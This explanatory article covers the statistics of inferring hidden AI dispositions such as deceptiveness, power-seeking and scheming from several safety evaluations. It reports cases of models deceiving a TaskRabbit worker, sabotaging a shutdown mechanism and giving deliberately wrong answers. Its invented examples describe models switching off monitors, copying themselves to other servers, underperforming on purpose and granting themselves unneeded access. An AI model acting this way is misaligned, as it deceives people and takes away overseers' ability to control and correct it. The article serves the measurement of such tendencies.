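# How many independent behavioural indicators it takes to infer a hidden disposition

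## Dispositions, indicators and the factor model

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test AI models for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people or seeking power. These tests, called safety evaluations, record what a model does in a set of scenarios. Evaluators usually also want to know how the model tends to behave in general, including in situations nobody has tried. They cannot observe this tendency directly, so they infer it from scores. An indicator is one observed score used as evidence of the tendency, such as the rate at which a model lies in one family of scenarios.

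Psychologists have worked on the same kind of inference for over a century, studying traits such as intelligence and anxiety rather than deceptiveness. Their main tool is factor analysis, which dates from Charles Spearman's work in 1904. It explains the correlations among many scores using a few unobserved variables. Factor analysis is part of structural equation modelling, a larger family of methods with exact rules about how many indicators an inference needs. Applying those rules to AI models requires a clear idea of what a disposition is and a little statistics.

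### What a disposition is

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and it exists even when it is not showing. The standard example in philosophy is fragility. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it has never broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) separates fragility's stimulus condition (something strikes the glass) from its manifestation (the glass breaks). The simplest analysis links the two with a conditional, so a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if something struck it.

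Philosophers have found problem cases for this analysis that matter for testing AI. A fragile glass inside good packing material survives a blow because the packing masks its fragility without removing it. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it mimics fragility if someone within earshot hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish they hear being struck. A test can therefore miss a disposition that is there, or produce the telltale behaviour in something that lacks it.

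The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all possible cases of striking, and that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of them. This suits evaluators, who report rates. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has a good way to weigh the cases against each other. A lying rate of 12 per cent has the same weakness, because it depends on which scenarios the evaluators happened to write.

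Fragility also shows in more than one way. A fragile thing may shatter when dropped or crack when twisted. Most metaphysicians accept such "multi-track" dispositions, though a few deny that there are any. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that many psychological concepts work like this too. His example in *Ivory Tower* (Borsboom, 2024) is resilience. To call John resilient is to claim that he could handle a stressful situation if someone put him in one. The list of such if-then sentences has no end, and only the disposition itself seems to hold it together. This is a puzzle for philosophers but partly good news for measurement, since each way the disposition shows is a possible indicator.

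Deceptiveness fits the pattern. Its stimulus condition is a situation in which someone else's false belief would serve a goal the system is pursuing. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, sorts its manifestations into falsification, concealment and equivocation. A strict instruction to be candid, or an obvious monitor, could mask it. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that the disposition to perform tasks successfully belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. If the same is true of deceptiveness, an evaluation measures a model together with its instructions and tools, and changing the instructions or tools may change the result.

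### Propensity and capability

Researchers in AI safety usually call a disposition of an AI system a propensity, meaning what the system tends to do, and contrast it with a capability, meaning what it can do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with shutdown in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute. A system might take steps to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the commands that would achieve this. Another might carry out the same sabotage competently when told to, but show no inclination towards it otherwise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has the capability to do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried"; whether it tries is a matter of propensity.

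Deception needs both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduce, lists the ability to deceive among model capabilities and the tendency to use it harmfully among model propensities. Lists of propensities can grow long. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, cover 28, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. (A battery is a set of evaluations that researchers give to the same models and interpret together.)

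A model's tendency to do something is hard to separate from its ability to do it when both affect the same score. A model may have a low deception rate because it rarely tries to deceive, or because it tries and does it badly. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wrote easy test questions so that lack of skill would not hide the tendency. Their statistical model treats propensities as unobserved variables.

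### Why one lie fits many explanations

The best-known lie by an AI model is probably the one in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4. The model posed as a blind person to get a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, details that retellings leave out. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the model had. The model misled the worker either way, but it is unclear how much the episode reveals about GPT-4's dispositions.

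Chance alone can produce behaviour that looks deceptive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an imaginary system that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it trades and keeps quiet. Nothing in the system selects the silence for its effect on anyone's beliefs, yet a grader who looks only at the outcome would mark it as deceptive. Language models normally choose their words by sampling from a probability distribution, so they can give a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability.

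A model may also misread its task. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers studied a test in which models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish maths problems. They found that the sabotage stopped once the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first.

Role-play is harder to exclude. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, looked at a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were. It also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice. It is doubtful that the model was deceiving anyone, since an actor who speaks false lines on stage is not deceiving the audience.

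The wording of a test can have the same effect. In another of their cases, a user asks a biology question, says that the right answer will complete a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then often told the user that the answer was meant to obstruct the plan. Smith and colleagues read this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the one-letter rule. They allow that the model might instead have been attempting deception and revealed it only because it lacked the capability to keep it hidden.

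Careful grading removes some of these alternatives. *AgentDecept* does not count task failures, tool errors or honest uncertainty as deception, and its definition makes no claim about intent. But grading cannot remove all of them, because outputs under sampled conditions "do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them" (*Functional Emotion Without Character*, 2026). The concept of a disposition can still be useful. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), early language models were too incoherent for talk of beliefs to be of much use, but highly capable ones behave consistently enough for such talk to predict what they do.

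The explanations predict different results on other tests. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be tricking its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same reasoning applies to a model that lied in the White House scenario. If role-play caused the lie, there is no particular reason to expect lies in a dull office task. If an ambiguous instruction caused it, rewording the test should remove the lie. A general tendency to deceive should raise the rate of lying in all of these tests, and models with more of it should tend to score higher on each one. The evidence is therefore in how scores on different tests correlate.

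### Variance and correlation

The test-takers here are AI models rather than people, as in psychology, and the data are a table with one row for each model and one column for each evaluation. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines the correlations among eight safety benchmarks across 134 models.

In an invented example, four models lie in 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the scenarios in one evaluation. The mean is 25, so the models deviate from it by −15, −5, +5 and +15. The variance, which measures how much the models differ, is the average of the squared deviations, or 125. Its square root, about 11.2, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives standardised scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whatever the original units were.

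The same four models, in the same order, lie in 20, 10, 40 and 30 per cent of scenarios on another evaluation. The correlation between the two evaluations is the average product of the models' standardised scores, which is 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that the standardised scores match exactly, and 0 that there is no linear relation between them. These measures depend on differences between models. If every model lied equally often, however deceptive they all were, the variance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

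### The one-factor model

The one-factor model is a hypothesis about where correlations come from. For each indicator it has an equation:

x = λF + e

Here x is an AI model's standardised score on the indicator. F is the factor, an unobserved variable that accounts for the correlations among the indicators. Each AI model has a single value of F, which is used in the equation for every indicator. The loading λ (lambda) is how strongly the indicator depends on the factor. The unique part e, also called the error, is the part of the score that the factor doesn't account for. It combines chance with whatever is specific to that indicator. UCLA's research computing office, OARC, describes the equation in its teaching materials as essentially a linear regression with an unobserved predictor.

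Because F has no natural units, analysts can give it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They also assume that the unique parts have a mean of 0 and are unrelated to F and to each other. Assuming that the unique parts are unrelated to each other expresses local independence, which means that among models with the same value of F, a high score on one indicator gives no information about the others.

Three invented evaluations of deceptiveness illustrate the factor model. In the trading evaluation, a model has made a forbidden trade and must report on it to a manager. In the coding evaluation, a model's program has failed its checks and the user asks how the work went. In the sales evaluation, a customer asks about a product with a known defect. Their loadings (λ) are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. The factor accounts for λ² of the variance in each score, and the rest is unique variance.

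| Evaluation | Loading | Variance from the factor | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Coding | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Sales | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The correlation between two of these evaluations follows from the equation. For standardised scores it is the average of x₁x₂ over all models, and multiplying out gives four terms:

x₁x₂ = (λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂) = λ₁λ₂F² + λ₁Fe₂ + λ₂Fe₁ + e₁e₂

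The average of F² is its variance, which is 1. The other three terms average to zero, since the unique parts are unrelated to the factor and to each other. This leaves λ₁λ₂, the product of the two loadings. Trading and coding therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, trading and sales at 0.48, and coding and sales at 0.42. The same steps, with F in place of the second score, show that each loading is the correlation between its indicator and the factor.

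If two unique parts were related, say because the same lenient judge graded both evaluations, the average of e₁e₂ would not be zero. It would add to the correlation and make the two evaluations look like better measures of a common factor than they are.

### Three separate questions

Evaluators can't observe the loadings directly, so they have to infer them from the correlations. They can do this only if the model is identified, meaning that its unknown quantities have only one solution when the correlations are known exactly. Here the unknowns are the loadings, so the model is identified if only one set of loadings could produce correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Collecting more data can't fix a model that is not identified, because even exact correlations would leave more than one solution.

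A developer deciding whether to release a particular AI system needs to know whether that system can be scored, and solving the equations for the loadings is not enough to establish this. Suppose the loadings are known and a system's value of F is one standard deviation above average. Its expected trading score is 0.8, but the unique part of the score has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the unique parts follow a normal distribution, about one in eleven such systems will score below average on the trading evaluation and look less deceptive than most, even though they are more deceptive.

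The factor may not be a disposition at all, and some psychometricians doubt that it is one even for human traits. In the equations, F is only whatever the three evaluations have in common. That could be deceptiveness, but if all three scenarios read like fiction, it could also be a readiness to play along with a story. The loadings and correlations would be the same in either case.

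## From one indicator to four: what each number makes knowable

Evaluators need three indicators to identify a single factor, and with a fourth they can check whether one factor is enough. Two indicators can identify the factor if the evaluators also measure another, related disposition. These numbers come from comparing how many quantities the evaluators can observe with how many they want to know.

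### The counting rule

With one indicator, evaluators can compute how much its scores vary across AI models. With two, they can compute two variances and one covariance, which is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means and equals the correlation when the scores are standardised. In general, p indicators have p(p+1)/2 variances and covariances, and each gives one equation. A one-factor model has 2p unknowns, a loading and a unique variance for each indicator.

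| Indicators | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |

Standardising the scores removes p equations and p unknowns, since each unique variance is then 1 − λ². With three indicators, for example, this leaves three correlations and three unknown loadings.

Under the counting rule, a model needs at least as many equations as unknowns to be identified. Brunner (2023), in *Structural Equation Models*, allows for exceptions at rare values of the unknowns. If two indicators correlated at exactly 1, for instance, both loadings would have to be 1, because a loading can't exceed 1. Real evaluations don't correlate perfectly, so these exceptions hardly matter.

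Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, though, so the rule is useful mainly for ruling models out. If the factor's variance is also unknown, four indicators give ten equations for nine unknowns, but the equations have infinitely many solutions. For example, a loading of 0.8 on a factor with a variance of 1 has the same effect on the scores as a loading of 0.4 on a factor with a variance of 4. The factor therefore needs a fixed scale, such as the variance of 1 used so far.

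### One indicator

For the trading evaluation on its own, the only equation is that the squared loading, λ², and the unique variance add up to 1. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 both satisfy it, with unique variances of 0.36 and 0.91 respectively, so deceptiveness might explain most of the differences between models or hardly any.

A single indicator can still be enough if its reliability is known from elsewhere. Under the working rules for structural equation models in *Identification* (Kenny, 2012), analysts can fix a lone indicator's error variance at its variance multiplied by one minus its reliability. If earlier research put the reliability of the trading evaluation at 0.64, its loading would be the square root of 0.64, or 0.8.

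The reliability is hard to obtain. It is the share of the variation in a score that would recur with other indicators of the same kind, so somebody must already have used other indicators to estimate it. Running the same evaluation twice is not a substitute, because the repeatable part of the score includes whatever is peculiar to the scenarios, such as how models react to financial jargon in the trading evaluation. Suppose the trading scores from two runs correlate at 0.9. Evaluators who took 0.9 as the reliability would calculate a loading of 0.95 instead of 0.8.

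Kenny also lets analysts set the error variance to zero if they can justify it theoretically. Anyone who reports a model's lying rate as a measurement of its deceptiveness makes this assumption, usually without stating it. It implies that models differ on that evaluation only because they differ in deceptiveness, and not because of chance or anything else.

### Two indicators

Adding the coding evaluation gives the evaluators a correlation of 0.56. This is the product of the two loadings, and many pairs of numbers have that product.

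| Trading loading | Coding loading | Trading variance from the factor | Coding variance from the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Every row fits the correlation exactly, so the true loadings, 0.8 and 0.7, cannot be recovered from it. In the first row, the coding evaluation is a perfect measure of deceptiveness and the trading evaluation is a poor one, while the last row has them reversed.

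Since neither loading can be above 1, the correlation means that neither can be below 0.56, so the factor must account for at least 31 per cent of the variance in each evaluation. But this holds only if the one-factor model is true, which can't be tested with two indicators. If the scores correlate only because the same judge graded both evaluations, the loadings on deceptiveness could be zero.

Kenny accepts two indicators on their own if the analyst sets their loadings equal. Each loading would then be √0.56, or about 0.75, which is close to the truth in this example but would be badly wrong if the true loadings were 1 and 0.56. Equal loadings are most plausible for two evaluations built from the same template. But such evaluations also share the template's quirks, which can correlate their errors, and Kenny's condition requires uncorrelated errors.

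### Three indicators

The sales evaluation correlates at 0.48 with trading and 0.42 with coding. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between trading and coding, r₁₃ for trading and sales, and r₂₃ for coding and sales. To find the trading loading, multiply the two correlations that involve trading and divide by the one that doesn't:

λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

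The coding and sales loadings cancel, which leaves λ₁ = 0.8. The same method gives squared loadings of 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49 for coding and 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36 for sales, so their loadings are 0.7 and 0.6.

The sales evaluation lets the evaluators compare the other two. Its correlations with trading and coding are in the ratio 8 to 7, and its own loading affects both equally, so the trading and coding loadings must also be in the ratio 8 to 7. The evaluators already knew that the product of those loadings was 0.56, so if both are positive, trading's is 0.8 and coding's is 0.7.

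Loadings of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would produce the same correlations as 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Bollen and Bauldry (2010), in *Model Identification and Computer Algebra*, use this case to distinguish local from global identification. A model is locally identified if no other solution lies close by, and globally identified if no other solution exists. The one-factor model with three indicators is only locally identified until the analyst chooses a sign. The choice is harmless because it only determines whether high values of the factor stand for deceptiveness or honesty.

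Setting the trading loading to 1, instead of setting the factor's variance to 1, fixes both the sign and the scale. The factor's variance is then 0.64, and the other loadings are 0.875 and 0.75, which are the old loadings divided by 0.8. The two versions contain the same information.

Three indicators are enough only under certain conditions. The three-indicator rule, as *Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, a chapter of Brunner's textbook, gives it, requires the following:

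- Each factor has at least three pure indicators with loadings other than zero. A pure indicator depends on one factor and on nothing else that the other indicators share. (Brunner's term is "reference variable".)
- Each factor has a scale and a direction. Either its variance is 1 and the sign of one loading is known, or the loading of one pure indicator is 1.
- The unique parts are independent of one another and of the factors.

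The first condition is needed because the formula fails when a loading is zero. If the sales evaluation had nothing to do with deceptiveness, its correlations with trading and coding would both be zero. The formula for the trading loading would then give 0.56 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The evaluators would learn that the sales loading was zero, but they would have only two useful indicators and know only the product of their loadings, 0.56. Brunner advises choosing indicators that "unquestionably reflect" the factor.

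The requirement that unique parts be independent is harder to meet, and evaluators can't tell from three indicators when it fails. Suppose that trading and coding share a judge, coding and sales share a scenario writer, and trading and sales share a long set of instructions, but nothing affects all three. If each shared cause produces a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.25 for every squared loading. The evaluators would conclude that all three evaluations load at 0.5 on a factor that doesn't exist.

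This can happen because the model is just identified, meaning it has as many unknowns as equations. It reproduces the correlations perfectly whenever it has a solution, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model.

### When three correlations have no solution

Some sets of three correlations can't come from a one-factor model. Suppose the correlations are 0.8 between trading and coding, 0.7 between trading and sales, and 0.5 between coding and sales. The squared trading loading is then 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12. The factor would have to account for 112 per cent of the variance in the trading scores, leaving a unique variance of −0.12, which is impossible because variances can't be negative. Statisticians call this a Heywood case.

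Real scores could have these correlations. Brunner names correlated errors as one source of negative variance estimates. Here, the true loadings could be 0.875 for trading, 0.625 for coding and 0.8 for sales. Those values match the correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 but imply only 0.55 between trading and coding. If a shared judge added another 0.25 to that correlation, the evaluators would observe 0.8 and calculate a loading above 1. Chance can also push a calculated loading above 1 in a small sample, particularly when the true loading is already close to 1.

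A single degree of deceptiveness also can't produce three correlations whose product is negative, because that product equals (λ₁λ₂λ₃)², and a square can't be below zero. Suppose models that lie more in trading also tend to lie more in coding (a correlation of 0.5) and in sales (0.4), but models that lie more in coding tend to lie less in sales (−0.3). The formula then gives a squared trading loading of −0.67, which is impossible for a real loading. Two negative correlations would be fine, because the product of all three would be positive. They would appear if the evaluators scored the sales evaluation for candour instead of lying, which would make the sales loading negative.

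For these reasons, Kenny adds two conditions to having three indicators. Each of the three correlations should be statistically significant, and their product should be positive. An impossible result shows that something in the model or the data is wrong. But many wrong models give possible results, as happened with the evaluations that had three separate shared causes.

### Four indicators

Suppose the evaluators add a hiring evaluation, in which a model has skipped some job applications and a recruiter asks whether it read them all. This evaluation has a loading of 0.5, so it correlates at 0.40 with trading, 0.35 with coding and 0.30 with sales. The evaluators now have six correlations from which to estimate four loadings.

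The two extra equations make it possible to test the model. Four indicators can be divided into two pairs in three ways. For each way, multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other:

- Trading with coding, and sales with hiring: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Trading with sales, and coding with hiring: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- Trading with hiring, and coding with sales: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

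A one-factor model with independent unique parts requires r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄ = r₁₄r₂₃, because all three products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. The differences between these products are called tetrads, and under the model they are all zero. Any two of the equalities imply the third, so only two are separate conditions, which matches having two more equations (ten) than unknowns (eight).

Suppose that a shared judge raises the correlation between trading and coding from 0.56 to 0.71. With three indicators, the evaluators would calculate loadings of about 0.90, 0.79 and 0.53 and have no reason to doubt them. With four, the first product becomes 0.71 × 0.30 = 0.213, while the other two stay at 0.168. The squared trading loading also now depends on which indicators the evaluators use to calculate it. It is 0.81 with coding and sales, but 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64 with sales and hiring. The second value is correct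 because its calculation doesn't involve the inflated correlation.

The test shows that something is wrong but not what. A first product that is too large could mean that trading and coding share a judge, or that sales and hiring share something. It could also mean that there are two dispositions, one behind trading and coding and the other behind sales and hiring. A model with two factors that correlate at 0.89 reproduces this set of correlations exactly. Choosing between these explanations requires further indicators or knowledge of how the evaluators made the evaluations.

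In real data the three products never match exactly, because estimated correlations contain chance errors. Analysts therefore test whether the mismatch is larger than chance would explain. This test is weak when the sample contains few AI models, so a flawed battery may still pass. Some faults also leave the products equal, as would happen if one judge inflated all six correlations in proportion to the loadings.

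A fourth indicator also protects against one of the indicators being useless. Brunner points out that four indicators can identify the model even if one loading is zero, and five can do so even if two are. Whether more are worth adding depends on how accurately the evaluators need to score each AI system.

### Two indicators for each of two dispositions

Evaluators often study several dispositions at once, which can reduce the number of indicators each one needs. Kenny (2011), in an earlier overview also titled *Identification*, says that two indicators per factor are usually enough if their errors are uncorrelated. The main exception is a model with one factor and no other variables, which needs three.

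Suppose the evaluators have only the trading and coding evaluations to measure deceptiveness, but also have two evaluations of power-seeking. The permissions evaluation records how often a model gives itself access rights that its task doesn't require, and the computing evaluation records how often it reserves more computing time than it needs. Their loadings on power-seeking are 0.6 and 0.5. The two dispositions correlate at 0.5, so more deceptive models also tend to seek more power.

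Two indicators in the same pair correlate at the product of their loadings, as before. For indicators in different pairs, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors. Trading and permissions, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

| | Coding | Permissions | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Coding | | 0.21 | 0.175 |
| Permissions | | | 0.30 |

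The permissions evaluation can now replace the sales evaluation used earlier. It correlates at 0.24 with trading and 0.21 with coding, so the ratio is again 8 to 7. The permissions loading and the factor correlation multiply both correlations, so they cancel in the ratio. The squared trading loading is 0.56 × 0.24 / 0.21 = 0.64, and the squared coding loading is 0.56 × 0.21 / 0.24 = 0.49.

Trading can be used in the same way to find the loadings of the power-seeking evaluations. The squared permissions loading is 0.30 × 0.24 / 0.20 = 0.36, and the squared computing loading is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.25. The factor correlation is then 0.24 / (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.5. There are ten equations and nine unknowns, which leaves one check. The products 0.24 × 0.175 and 0.20 × 0.21 should be equal, and both are 0.042.

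The two-indicator rule has these conditions, again following Brunner:

- There are at least two factors.
- Each factor has at least two pure indicators.
- Each factor has a scale and a direction, fixed in either of the ways that the three-indicator rule allows.
- Each factor correlates with at least one other factor.
- The unique parts are independent of one another and of the factors.

A related rule covers adding one disposition with two indicators to a battery that is already identified. The new indicators must be pure, with unique parts independent of each other and of all the old ones. The new factor must have a scale and correlate with at least one existing factor, and every existing factor must have a pure indicator. In Kenny's version, a second factor is unnecessary if both new indicators correlate with a single indicator of something else whose error is unrelated to theirs.

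The loadings can be calculated only if the factors correlate. If deceptiveness and power-seeking were unrelated, all four correlations between indicators in different pairs would be zero, and the calculation for trading would become 0.56 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Four of the ten equations would not constrain the loadings, leaving six equations for eight unknowns. The trading and coding loadings could again be 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.56 and 1.

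Real factors rarely correlate at exactly zero, but a weak correlation is nearly as bad. The table below shows the squared trading loading calculated first from exact correlations, then with r₁₃ 0.02 too low and r₂₃ 0.02 too high. Indicator 3 is the permissions evaluation.

| Factor correlation | r₁₃ | r₂₃ | Squared loading, exact | Squared loading, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
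| 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.084 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.56 |

Assuming errors of 0.02 is optimistic. Even with 134 AI models, the number in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the typical chance error in a correlation near zero is about 0.09. When the factor correlation is 0.1, errors that large could produce almost any answer.

This problem is called empirical under-identification, a term that Bollen and Bauldry trace to a 1979 work by Kenny. The model is identified in principle, but the observed correlations are so close to a case without a unique solution that the estimates are worthless. The problem can also affect three indicators of one factor if one loading is close to zero. Evaluators who plan on two indicators per disposition therefore rely on the dispositions being clearly related. If they expect the dispositions to be unrelated,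 they need three indicators for each.

### More general rules

The rules so far assume that every indicator is pure and that all unique parts are independent. In *The FC1 Rule of Identification for Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, Davis (1993) still required each indicator to load on only one factor but allowed complicated patterns of correlated errors. The rule works for any number of factors and indicators. It is sufficient for identification but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be identified. Robert O'Brien published further rules in 1994 for simple models with several factors and correlated errors.

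*A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models* (Reilly, 1995) covers models in which each indicator loads on one factor. A model that meets the paper's condition is identified, and one that fails it is not. The condition also applies to parts of a model, so it can help evaluators find which disposition lacks adequate indicators.

Many safety evaluations probably depend on more than one disposition. *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Arbitrary Complexity* (Reilly and O'Brien, 1996) extended the rules to such cases by breaking a complicated model into pieces to which the simpler rules apply. It also gives a rule that settles whether almost all published models of this kind are identified. The exception is the multitrait-multimethod model, in which every score depends on both a trait and a method of measurement. Kenny warns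 all but "the most adventurous researchers" against estimating that model, because it is so often empirically under-identified. A battery in which each score reflects both a disposition and a particular judge would have the same structure.

*Two Rules of Identification for Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Davis, 2009) goes beyond factor analysis to models in which factors can influence one another. One of its rules is sufficient for identification. The other, the "2+ emitted paths rule", is necessary and concerns whether each unobserved variable has at least two arrows leading from it to other variables. Bollen and Davis recommend combining rules piece by piece when no single rule covers a whole model.

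According to Bollen and Bauldry, researchers seldom use any of these rules and instead rely on warnings from their software. The software checks only for other solutions near the one it has found, using estimates that contain chance errors. Bollen and Bauldry ran one model twice on the same data, changing only the starting values. The two runs gave different answers about how strongly two factors influenced each other, and the software gave no warning either time. Bollen and Bauldry add that researchers have published models that were not identified and had to correct them later.

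### Two scores for deception on harmless prompts

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures deception with two scores and bases part of its argument on the correlation between them. It tests whether language models deceive when nothing in the prompt encourages it. Each prompt is a logic puzzle that lists, in random order, who can contact whom along a chain of people, and asks whether the first person can reach the last. Some chains are complete, and others are missing one link. The study tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people.

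The first score, for deceptive intention, compares a model's accuracy on complete chains with its accuracy on broken ones. A model that does much better on complete chains leans towards inventing links, which Wu and colleagues call fabrication. One that does much better on broken chains leans towards ignoring links, which they call concealment. They also asked each question in a reversed form to cancel out any general preference for answering yes or no.

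The second score, for deceptive behaviour, uses a follow-up question. After answering a question about a long broken chain, the model gets a shorter question about the same missing link. The score is the rate at which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as what the model believes and the long answer as what it chooses to express.

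They acknowledge that neither score is enough alone. A model with a high intention score may sincerely hold a systematic false belief, and one with a high behaviour score may be guessing at questions too hard for it. Across the 16 models, the behaviour score and the size of the intention score had a rank correlation above 0.69. For most models, both scores also rose as the chain got longer. The researchers conclude that deception emerges systematically as problems get harder.

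If the rank correlation of 0.69 is treated as an ordinary correlation, then in a one-factor model it is the product of the two scores' loadings. These could be 0.69 and 1, 1 and 0.69, or any pair in between with the same product. The factor might therefore account for only 48 per cent of the variance in one of the scores, and we can't tell which. Even if the 16 models were drawn at random, sampling error alone would allow a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

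A more serious problem is that both scores depend on answers to the same kind of question. When a model wrongly reports that a long broken chain is complete, the mistake pushes its intention score towards fabrication and is also half of what counts as deceptive behaviour. A model that loses track of long chains and then assumes they are complete would do badly on both scores without any tendency to mislead. The unique parts of the two scores would then be correlated, and 0.69 would no longer be even the product of the loadings.

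Wu and colleagues have an argument that doesn't depend on the correlation. If a model scores high on both measures, random guessing can't easily explain its consistent lean, and a fixed false belief can't explain why it gets the short question right. This is a good reason to use both scores, but it doesn't rule out a model that loses track of long chains and falls back on a default answer. Such a model would show a consistent lean on long chains and still get short ones right.

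One of their experiments suggests that the scores respond to different things. They added a message in which the user expresses a strong hunch that a path exists. For GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, the intention score moved towards fabrication, while the behaviour score hardly changed. If the message had made the models more deceptive in general, and both scores were good indicators of that, both should have risen. The behaviour score may have a low loading, or the message may only have made the models more inclined to agree with the user. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single correlation.

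One more evaluation of deception would not be enough, because the formula for three indicators would still use the inflated 0.69. Two more would be enough if neither involved chain puzzles and their unique parts were independent of each other and of the puzzle scores. Suppose each new evaluation correlated at 0.4 with both puzzle scores and at 0.5 with the other new evaluation. The squared loading of each puzzle score would be 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32, which doesn't depend on the 0.69. The common factor would then account for only 0.32 of the 0.69 correlation between the puzzle scores, and the remaining 0.37 would come from something else they share.

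## When the disposition is a type and not a degree

The factor model treats a disposition as a matter of degree, but people often describe scheming (secretly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate) as something a model either does or doesn't do. Latent class analysis is the counterpart of factor analysis for dispositions of this kind. It also needs at least three indicators, or two if evaluators can test two groups of AI models, one with more scheming than the other. When very few models scheme, however, even the required number of indicators reveals little.

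### The latent class model

Latent class analysis assumes that each AI model belongs to one of a few unobserved types, or latent classes, which here are schemers and non-schemers. Each indicator gives a yes-or-no result, and "yes" counts as positive. An indicator's sensitivity is the share of schemers that test positive, and its specificity is the share of non-schemers that test negative. Local independence now means that, within each type, the result on one indicator gives no information about the others.

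In an invented example, a fifth of AI models scheme, and three evaluations test for scheming. The monitor evaluation records whether a model switches off a program monitoring it, the copying evaluation records whether it copies itself to another server, and the effort evaluation records whether it deliberately does poor work. Each evaluation's gap is the positive rate among schemers minus the positive rate among other models, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

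| Evaluation | Positive among schemers | Positive among non-schemers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Copying | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With k indicators there are 2^k possible patterns of results. Their frequencies add up to 1, so 2^k − 1 of them are free to vary, and each gives one equation. There are 2k + 1 unknowns: the share of models that scheme, and each indicator's positive rate among models that scheme and among models that don't.

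| Indicators | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Three is the minimum, as it was for a single factor, and a fourth indicator again makes it possible to test the model.

### Solving for three indicators

Pepe and Janes (2005) showed in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* that the unknowns can be calculated by hand for three tests. If π is the share of models that scheme and d₁ and d₂ are the gaps of two indicators, the indicators' covariance is π(1 − π)d₁d₂. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0768 for monitor and copying, 0.064 for monitor and effort, and 0.048 for copying and effort.

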